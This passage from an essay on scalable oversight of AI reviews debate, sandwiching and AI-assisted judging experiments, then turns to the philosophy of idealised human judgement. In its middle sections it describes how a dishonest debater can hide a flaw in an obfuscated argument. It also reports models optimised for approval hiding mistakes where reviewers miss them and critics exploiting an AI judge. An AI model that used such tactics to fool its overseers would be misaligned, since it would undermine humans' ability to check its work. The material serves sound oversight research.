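The forecasters' combined predictions were quite accurate. Their average score was about what someone would get by giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. Online crowd workers, who made less effort and worked under several disadvantages, scored about as badly as someone who gave a 5% chance to an event that happened. Van Nostrand's own first guesses, which she made in three minutes each, scored about the same as the crowd workers' predictions. The forecasters cost an estimated 20% more per question than asking her directly, so the method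 didn't yet save money.

Forecasters were scored on how well they predicted Van Nostrand's judgement, even when it was wrong. Suppose she is wrong about one claim in ten after 45 minutes. A forecaster who predicts her perfectly will get a perfect score while being wrong about a tenth of the claims, and a forecaster who knows the truth about every claim will lose points on that tenth unless she can be persuaded. The analysis couldn't detect such errors because it assumed that Van Nostrand was unbiased and treated her average estimate as the true value.

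The forecasters may also have influenced her. Before making each judgement, she read the sources and models they had posted, with their opinions removed. This probably helped her research, but it also let a forecaster make a prediction come true by posting evidence for only one side.

The organisers checked whether her judgements were stable. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and gave new estimates. They reported that she was highly consistent. This slightly supports the idea that a careful person's conclusions survive further work, but only two claims received any, and consistency doesn't show that her conclusions were right.

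### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate avoids the enormous trees that troubled Ought by following only one branch, but this requires a debater who can find the branch with the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that debaters could fail to do this. People with a good knowledge of physics debated physics problems in front of judges who knew much less. Early judges were often careless, so the researchers accepted later judges only if they got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

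Many of the problems had fixes. In a debate about melting icebergs, for example, a debater used "the iceberg" to include an air bubble in one part of the argument and exclude it in another. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy answers without information about which meaning will be convenient later. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

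Obfuscated arguments were harder to deal with. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. It is extremely hard to factor, but a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A slightly adapted version of their example works like this:

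1. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. If so, it has no prime factor up to its square root.
2. He splits this into two claims. One is that there is no factor below some number X, and the other is that there is none between X and the square root. He chooses X so that each claim seems equally likely to be false.
3. He splits each range again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false.

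The honest debater knows that one claim must be false, but she would have to factor the number to find out which. She can say only that any particular claim has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if the judge could check individual claims, he would have to check 512 of them to have an even chance of finding the false one.

A dishonest debater can also complain that a long, correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is flawed, almost any step that the judge checks will be sound. Here the honest debater could probably expose the trick by explaining how the quick test works. In physics, the researchers thought they could disguise the trick much better by choosing subclaims that an honest debater might also use and that had about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer was wrong.

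Honest arguments in these debates were also long. The researchers had written out less than half of one and already had around 30 steps. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side, and the researchers thought that requiring this was probably unreasonable. They expected amplification to have a similar problem, since a person might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. The resulting tree could look just like a good one until somebody expanded all of it.

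There is limited evidence that people can reliably write arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written several such arguments and judged for themselves that the flaws were hard to find, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them. Still, the RSA example shows that a debater's failure to find a mistake doesn't prove that there isn't one.

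### Replies to obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would probably find any flaw that mattered. The argument would have to be short, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions.

Prover-estimator debate addresses the problem more directly, because Bob can express doubt without locating the flaw. In the RSA example, he could give each of the 1,024 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't expect to gain by challenging any of his estimates. The drawback is that even a true claim needs a stable argument.

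Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate such an argument with a large change to a computer program. Alice supplies enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob has doubts about each individual test. This standard seems reasonable for software, where programmers can often add overlapping tests. It is harder to see what would replace those tests in an argument about what a film critic meant.

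The case for the protocol rests on mathematical proofs, not experiments with human judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judge. Those experiments can show whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one, but they don't measure how people respond to a long argument in which every step looks plausible. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was more excited about research on making debate work in practice.

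## Experiments with human judges assisted by AI

To test whether AI assistance makes people better judges, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They choose questions that experts can answer, or that anyone could answer after reading a long text, and give them to people who lack the expertise or the text. An AI model helps these people, and the researchers count how many of their answers are right. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed a version of this design in 2021, called it sandwiching, because the model should do better than the participants but worse than the experts.

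### Early results

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with an AI assistant while they answered multiple-choice questions. On exam questions from many subjects, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant. On questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to read, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant. Across the prompting methods the researchers tried, the assistant alone scored at most 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the story questions.

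These results were encouraging, but they come from only eight people. The researchers hired ten and excluded two who scored 84% and 89% without help, because the design requires participants who know less than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which nobody can show them in real oversight. And they were often too confident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time.

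The next experiments tested debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly students with debating experience, on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of questions. In both studies, the debaters could show the judge short quotations that software had checked against the story. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

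| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues scored 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In the earlier study, debate made no clear difference when GPT-4 argued, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the only adviser and argued for a wrong answer, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers.

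Some of the judges' mistakes looked easy to fix. About two dozen human debates ended in a wrong verdict. In nearly half of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply.

Michael and colleagues kept only questions on which everyone who had read the story without a time limit had chosen the same answer. But the debaters, who had also read the stories, still rated the official answer as a toss-up 10% of the time and as wrong or probably wrong another 3% of the time. The researchers told judges to pick the answer the question writer had marked as correct, so a judge who understood the story better than the writer could be scored as wrong.

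### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman's participants credited their success partly to cross-examining the assistant, for example by asking about each possible answer separately and looking for inconsistencies. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) checked the transcripts to see whether this had helped. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they asked the assistant nothing. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

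People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so these figures don't show that cross-examination did harm. But Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the good results, that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

This strategy could explain most of the participants' improvement, leaving little to attribute to cross-examination. Suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead accepted the assistant's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time, its accuracy with ordinary prompting, they would score about 76%. Their actual score with the assistant was 75%. The 76% estimate is a little high, because the assistant was probably less accurate on questions that people couldn't answer.

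The participants' votes also fit this explanation, since people who share the assistant's mistakes should gain less from voting together. A weighted vote among four unaided people raised accuracy on the exam questions from 57% to 66%, but a vote among four assisted people raised it only from 75% to 78%.

On the story questions, voting helped assisted people much more, raising their accuracy from 77% to 86%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and conversation length. Participants couldn't already know what happened in a made-up story, but they had the text, and some asked the assistant for quotations and then searched for them. They could therefore check its answers against something other than their own knowledge, which they couldn't do on the exam questions.

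The strategy of answering what one knows will stop working as models improve. Once a model knows everything the person knows, overruling it adds nothing, so the pair can do no better than the model alone.

### People who did worse than the model

Recchia and colleagues then tried questions that few participants could answer themselves. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. They then discussed the questions with GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending a median of about seven minutes on each. Before the discussion, half of them also read two arguments written by an AI model, one for each answer.

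The model's answers were right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it scored 69%, so they would have done better to always accept its answers. People who had also read both arguments scored 73%, and the difference between that and 75% could be due to chance. The planned tests did not find that reading both arguments improved accuracy overall.

The arguments seem to have helped when the model was wrong. A longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in those cases, participants who had read both sides were right more often than those who had not. But they were less willing to adopt the model's answer in general, and because the model was usually right, the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall. The researchers had not planned the comparison for wrong answers in advance, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it. The result is still useful, because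 a method that helps only when the model is wrong could be valuable even if it leaves average accuracy unchanged.

In 72 cases, participants answered correctly although the model had originally answered incorrectly. In 20 of these, the model's replies during the conversation supported the right answer. In 40, participants had led the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to check a model without knowing the subject, but it won't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

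### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave people more time and let them use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on the same kinds of subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

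GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six questions to research to check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with these questions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so participants each did about 16 hours of research without, on average, improving on the answers they started with.

The guidance may have failed because it was mediocre. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with the guidance did slightly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who received clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer on most of the questions.

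More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research even when the answers were wrong, and the bonus didn't prevent this. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research did help them somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a reason to believe it. This can be reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing wrong should then raise their confidence to about 83%. But they should also reject the wrong answers that their research exposes, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, probably because they overestimated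 how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one. The researchers suggest that participants also grew more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the model's reasoning, whether or not it settled the question.

Ten other people answered the same questions with no AI help and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw the answers without the guidance. If each person who saw the answers without the guidance had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. Their scores were closer together than that, so they must have tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong.

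Combining several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Five people who each score 73% and make independent mistakes would reach about 87% by majority vote, whereas five who all accept GPT-4's answers would stay at 75%. Unaided people would share some mistakes too, and a group of ten is small, but the comparison suggests that developers should collect people's own answers before showing them the model's.

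Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of assistance, using non-expert judges and questions with only two possible answers. They say that the results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that experts might show less bias. The models also date from 2023. A current model would get more of these questions right, but a non-expert would probably find its remaining mistakes harder to detect.

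Like most research on oversight, these experiments counted correct verdicts but did not measure whether people who rejected a wrong answer had found the error in it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and that this success may not carry over to harder problems. Researchers could use their collection of flawed solutions, in which experts have described the errors, to test whether judges find the actual errors.

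### Where assistance has helped

People and AI systems can do better together than either does alone if each has knowledge the other lacks. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The combination typically beat both when people were better than the AI system at a task, but typically did worse than the system alone when the system was better. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where the AI system is better, so this pattern is discouraging, though the experiments are older than today's models.

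Rater assistance, meaning AI help for the people who rate a model's work, has had better results when it presents reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to accept it. In *DeepFact*, for example, specialists became much more accurate once an AI system challenged existing verdicts on the claims they were checking.

Debate has also helped people who, unlike the judges of unfamiliar stories, already had opinions on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease correctly 70% of the time after a debate between two AI systems, and 60% of the time after consultancy with a single AI adviser. The single adviser could talk people out of correct beliefs. When it argued against their initial judgement, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 66% to 53%. Debate helped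 people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no text to quote from, which removed another advantage that earlier judges had. Each of the 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

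Part of the gain from debate may be due to the low starting point, since participants who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, to 50% on average. The percentages correspond to a group of 92 people, and a score of 57.6% in a group that size is not clearly better than chance. However, people in another condition also read debates, before a group discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. Together the two groups were right about 61% of the time, which would be unlikely if debate had no effect. Debate seems to have helped these judges modestly.

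Combining the judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. This fits Paritosh's advice to keep judgements separate. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the judges.

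People would still have been more accurate if they had asked a model. Claude Sonnet 4, which is weaker than the debaters, picked the true statement about 85% of the time before reading a debate and 79% of the time afterwards. Debate improved people's judgement but didn't bring their accuracy close to Sonnet 4's initial accuracy. Human judges still serve a purpose, because oversight is meant to protect against a model that people can't trust. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so a few of the answers marked as correct may be wrong.

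### Work optimised for approval

In all these experiments, the human judges' verdicts had no effect on the model. In real oversight, developers use the verdicts to train the model, and the training changes which mistakes remain.

For example, suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that each round of training removes only the kinds of mistake that reviewers caught.

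| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Mistakes reviewers catch | Mistakes reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 81 | 9 | 73 |

The model has improved, but by less than the reviewers would think. After training, they catch 91% fewer mistakes but miss only 27% fewer. The share they catch has fallen from half to about one in nine, although their skill hasn't changed.

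Bowkis and colleagues argue that, through this process, optimising for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Real training could have a worse effect than the example suggests. A model can earn approval by making a mistake look right as well as by avoiding it, so the number of mistakes that reviewers miss could rise.

The human computing offices had this problem much less. Taylor forgot carries by accident, and nobody had adjusted his methods over thousands of rounds until only the errors a checker would miss were left. If a comparer caught most of the slips in one month of the *Nautical Almanac*, Maskelyne could expect a similar result the next month. Keach and Robbins were the exception, because they copied from each other and so their tables agreed whether or not they were right.

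Reviewers' success with ordinary mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how they will do with a trained system. This applies to the experiments above, and to the error rate ε in Irving's model if researchers measure it on ordinary questions. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch for other reasons too. Some will be unlike any that a person would make. For instance, an AI agent might give a safety test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. AI agents can also produce work much faster than people can review it, and reviewers in a hurry will miss more.

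Better conditions for reviewers should help. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training judges carefully, requiring AI agents to point out their important decisions, and organising discussion or adversarial review. They doubt these measures will be enough for the hardest research questions. Splitting a question up is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but experts will still disagree about some parts, as the researchers in *TASTE* did.

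Someone must also combine the parts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same unproven assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers, even if a reviewer finds no fault in any of them. The many logarithm tables that came from Vlacq had the same problem, but Babbage could trace the six errors he found to one printed book, while an assumption that ten papers share may not be written down in any of them.

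Debate might make optimisation less dangerous, because it rewards a second system for exposing the first one's mistakes. Khan and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges. Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments made the judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, where greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

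In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. They used the known answers only to measure the results. When the model learned from the judge's approval alone, approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy eventually fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge saw a critique before each verdict, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

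Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critiques and 72.6% without them. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critiques closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate created a similar problem. In early runs, the critic learned to exploit the judge and won almost every time, until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. They think such exploitation will probably happen unless developers restrict the players. The limit also left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

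The judge in this experiment was an AI model that stayed the same throughout training, so human judges might do better or worse. They could learn to recognise a misleading argument after seeing it several times, which a fixed model can't do. But they would have to stay careful over thousands of verdicts, most of them on work that looked right.

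## Whether the idealised human verdict is well defined

The experiments with assisted judges had answer keys. Scalable oversight matters most on questions that have no key, and many schemes use what careful people would conclude under better conditions as a substitute. This works only if there is such a conclusion and only one. The argument that there is has four premises:

1. A person's judgement is in error when it departs from what that person would endorse on reflection.
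2. More time and more help remove errors.
3. As the errors disappear, the person's judgement settles.
4. Every reasonable way of providing the time and help leads to the same settled judgement.

If all four premises hold, a question has exactly one idealised answer, and developers can aim for it without knowing what it is. Philosophers have debated similar premises for decades, because several influential theories use almost the same idealisation to define what is good for a person.

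### Errors as departures from what a person would endorse

Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water may want to drink it, even though it would be bad for them. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a person's good is what they would want if they could foresee the consequences. But a fully informed person would lack some wishes that an ordinary person ought to have. As an article co-written by the forum user crazy88 points out, a filmgoer has good reason to look up the film's start time, but a fully informed version of the filmgoer would already know it. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want their actual self to want. Connie Rosati calls such accounts Ideal Advisor theories.

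These theories explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them without appealing to any standard outside the person. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a similar case about morality. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken, and you would have no reason to reflect.

The philosopher David Enoch doubted that defenders of these theories could justify the idealisation. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains Enoch's objection with a watch. Charging the battery makes a watch more reliable because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would improve nothing. Similarly, if a person's judgement makes an answer right, it is unclear why their judgement after a week's thought should count for more than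 their judgement today.

Enoch considered other justifications for idealising. Idealised theories give more plausible verdicts than theories based on people's actual desires, but he thought this alone was not enough to support them. People do try to imagine their options vividly before choosing, but he thought they do so because they believe they are discovering something independent of themselves. He allowed one exception, for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

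Sobel replied with the example of a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers might have people cleanse their palates between flavours and vary the order, without any view about which flavour people ought to prefer. These precautions give tasters an accurate impression of each ice cream. A preference based on a false impression is, in a sense, not really for that ice cream. Sobel also doubted that philosophers had rigged their theories to produce the verdicts they wanted, because nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want. Enoch continued the exchange in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

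Sobel's reply gives a good reason to tell people more about their options, but no account of how they should weigh what they learn. A person comparing two transit designs could know exactly what each would be like and still have to decide how much extra risk a shorter wait is worth.

The premise is false for arithmetic. The three people who calculated the position of χ Cephei would all have endorsed the same number, even though it was wrong.

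### Whether time and help remove errors

Time and help clearly correct some mistakes, such as the one about the bleach. It is harder to say what counts as a correction when they change what a person cares about. In an essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards would say it had opened her eyes. Her idealised judgement therefore depends on whether the idealising process includes reading the novel.

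One possible rule excludes any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as a speaker who can convince people of anything. This rule would also seem to exclude people's attachment to their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. It wouldn't exclude the novel, which works because of what it says.

Rosati argued that a fully informed adviser might be too different from the person being advised to have any authority over them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. The woman may lack that empathy, so she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because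 an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want them to.

Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of obliviousness, the adviser would have to appreciate both fully. Appreciating each one takes a certain kind of character, and someone who could adopt either character might have none of their own on which to base a preference.

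*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994), which predates Sobel's reply to Enoch, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has had many first kisses can't find out what another would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. Sobel considers an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. The adviser might also see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

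Defenders have offered several replies, some of which the writer Gwern collects in *Against utilitarianism*. Anton Tupa argued that an adviser could assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Stephen Campbell thought a roughly accurate ranking of lives would be enough, since people manage with rough comparisons every day. Rosati also objected that these theories tie people to their current motives. Beaulieu (1997) replied that those motives include a person's ideals about who to become. Mark Murphy gave up idealisation and returned to what people actually want. For oversight, that would mean relying on people's present ratings, which is the problem idealisation was supposed to solve.

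Norlin more usefully proposes that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. This excludes impossible feats such as living every life, and no oversight scheme could provide more anyway. But what people can know depends on how much time and help they have, so this definition leaves the main question open. Don Loeb noted a similar problem with limiting the information to the science of a person's own day, which would make their good depend on when they happened to live.

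Most questions that a reviewer of AI systems faces don't require anyone to live several lives. For these questions, experiments can test whether time and help remove errors. We can't assume that time and help do so, because the freelancers who researched GPT-4's wrong answers became more confident in them.

### Whether the process settles

Christiano's definition of considered judgement, J = R[J], guarantees that some set of answers would survive further reflection, but not that reflection will lead to them. Suppose a contrarian asks J a yes-or-no question and, if J says yes with probability p, says yes with probability 1 − p. The only considered judgement is then p = 1/2, because reflection changes every other value. Someone who starts at 90% will move to 10%, then back to 90%, and will never reach 1/2.

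If a person always contradicted the copy below them, the answer from a tree of copies would depend on the number of levels. If the copy at the bottom said yes, the next would say no and the one above it yes. Few people are like this, but some questions could have a similar effect. For example, if every copy is asked which promising field of research everyone is neglecting, and they all choose the same one and act on it, the field is no longer neglected.

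Reflection can also settle on a bad answer. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to repeat it, whatever question they are answering. The virus would satisfy his equation. He thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions directly, and he expected close scrutiny to catch milder cases. If it couldn't, he would concentrate on sets of questions whose answers don't depend on each other in a circle.

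A person's approval of the idealisation process afterwards is weak evidence that it went well. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about making paperclips could easily approve of the brainwashing, since it led them to make more paperclips.

He also has trouble deciding where the reflection should stop. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten spending a thousand years checking each step. But he could always ask for a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checkers, so it feels like a contest to name the largest number. Any stopping point would need a justification unless longer reflection kept giving the same answer.

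The same problem arises as a person changes over a lifetime. Sobel argued that informed versions of one person at different ages may give conflicting advice, and that choosing one age seems arbitrary. The participants whose choices about kidney patients drifted over a few weeks faced a small version of this problem. The article co-written by crazy88 proposes simulating several versions of the person and having them vote and make trades, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This would produce one answer, but it could depend on which versions could vote and on the voting rules.

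### Whether reasonable versions agree

Even if every process settled, different processes might settle on different answers. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in a claim and moves halfway towards the conclusion of each argument they read. If they read an argument for the claim and then one against it, their confidence goes to 75% and then 37.5%. In the opposite order, it goes to 25% and then 62.5%. Even after alternating between the arguments many times, the reader will end up at about 33% if they stop after the argument against, and about 67% if they stop after the argument for.

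Real people are less mechanical, but even philosophers' judgements depend on the order in which they see cases, including after they have been told to reflect. A careful reader might notice this and average the judgements across orders. That would be sensible, but averaging is a choice of method, and other methods could give different answers.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the method and finds problems with all three. The facts alone don't settle how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition about a particular case. Simplicity is a good guide in physics if the truth in physics is often simple, but that is no reason to expect values to be simple.

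Another option is to base the idealised verdict on the person's current views about how to reflect, but people can be as conflicted about methods as about anything else. This approach would also make their views on method immune to correction, yet someone who learns that their preferred method would lead them to abandon a value they cherish may reasonably start to doubt the method.

The last option is to use whichever method the person would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, like asking a group to choose the best voting system by using the best voting system.

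Defenders can reply that the methods may still converge. Carlsmith accepts that they might, and that a vague standard can be useful. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are definitely bald. Similarly, his idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he spent his life that way. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* also argued that a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives.

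The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and rely on the wishes that converge. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition".

The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that idealised judgement is well defined on questions where reasonable versions of the process agree. Nobody knows how many such questions there are. The experts who rated philosophical arguments for Cooper and colleagues settled most but not all of their large disagreements.

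### HCH as a way to make the ideal precise

Christiano has acknowledged that long reflection is a vague ideal. In an online discussion, one participant asked why anyone expected HCH to give the same benefits as a person thinking for a long time. Another gave the example of copies of one person dividing up a search for a house. Christiano said that this was what he had in mind, if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would. He added that the idea of a human thinking for 10,000 years was "not really clear", and described HCH as a kind of operationalisation of it, a definite procedure to stand in for the idea.

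He also warned that people tend to assume the long-thinking person would keep good intentions, but neither HCH nor actually keeping someone alive for 10,000 years would automatically ensure this. Another participant suggested that the argument for safety needs only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. The original questioner found that clearer, because HCH and a long-thinking person have quite different structures.

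HCH is more definite than the verdict of a person who thinks for 10,000 years. We would have to say who keeps that person company, what they read, and how they stay sane and remember their earlier work. HCH needs a description of only one short period of work, which every copy repeats. In Christiano's essay on considered judgement, each question and each answer is a computer file of up to one gigabyte, and the person and their surroundings are the same every time, so only the question and the available answers from J vary.

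Somebody still has to choose the person, the instructions and the time allowed for each step. A cautious person and an impatient one may prefer different transit designs, and their copies will inherit the preference. Instructions to consider accidents first may lead to a different design from instructions to consider journey times first. Christiano says his own answers would not be reasonable if he had only a few seconds for each.

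Suppose developers are choosing between three people, three sets of instructions and three time limits, which gives 27 equally precise versions of HCH. If all 27 give the same verdict, the choice makes no difference. If 14 favour one transit design and 13 the other, the developers can't determine from the definition of HCH which verdict is the judgement of careful humans.

Precision alone is easy to achieve. For example, a city could define its best transit design as the first in alphabetical order. HCH is a better standard because its answers come from people trying to answer well, but this is equally true of all 27 versions. Precision is useful in practice because it lets experimenters change one choice at a time, at least in small trees, and see whether the answer changes.

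### Arithmetic, facts and values

How much this matters depends on the question. In arithmetic and proof, the answer doesn't depend on what anyone would conclude. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. A panel of careful specialists might well have endorsed this at any time in the next 197 years. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Any computer can check this sum instantly, and that is enough to show that the panel would have been wrong, without appealing to an ideal mathematician's verdict.

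Reflection can't replace evidence on empirical questions. Christiano gives the example of exactly how much Mars weighs. His considered judgement would be wrong unless he had the relevant data or could collect it within the few days allowed. He doesn't see this as a serious drawback for a machine that asks what to do, because the right answer may be to run an experiment. But the results can come late. It may take ten years to learn whether a city's transit system works, and a developer may learn that an AI system is dangerous only after releasing it.

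Some people hold that human judgement defines the answer to questions of value. Norlin compares this to a standard account of colour, on which something is yellow if it looks yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Likewise, something might be good for a person if it would look good to them when they were well informed. Value seems harder to define this way because people can largely agree to judge colours in daylight with normal eyesight, but have no similar agreement about the right conditions for judging a life or a transit system.

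Others think that whether a desire is reasonable depends on the value of its object, rather than the reverse. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. If Griffin is right, even an ideal judge could be wrong about values, and there is no proof checker or experiment to reveal the mistake.

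| Kind of question | What makes an answer right | What can correct people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and proof | Facts about numbers or what follows from the axioms | A proof checker, differencing or a second method |
| Empirical | The state of the world | Observation, sometimes years later |
| Value | Disputed, but perhaps human judgement itself | Mainly other human judgements |

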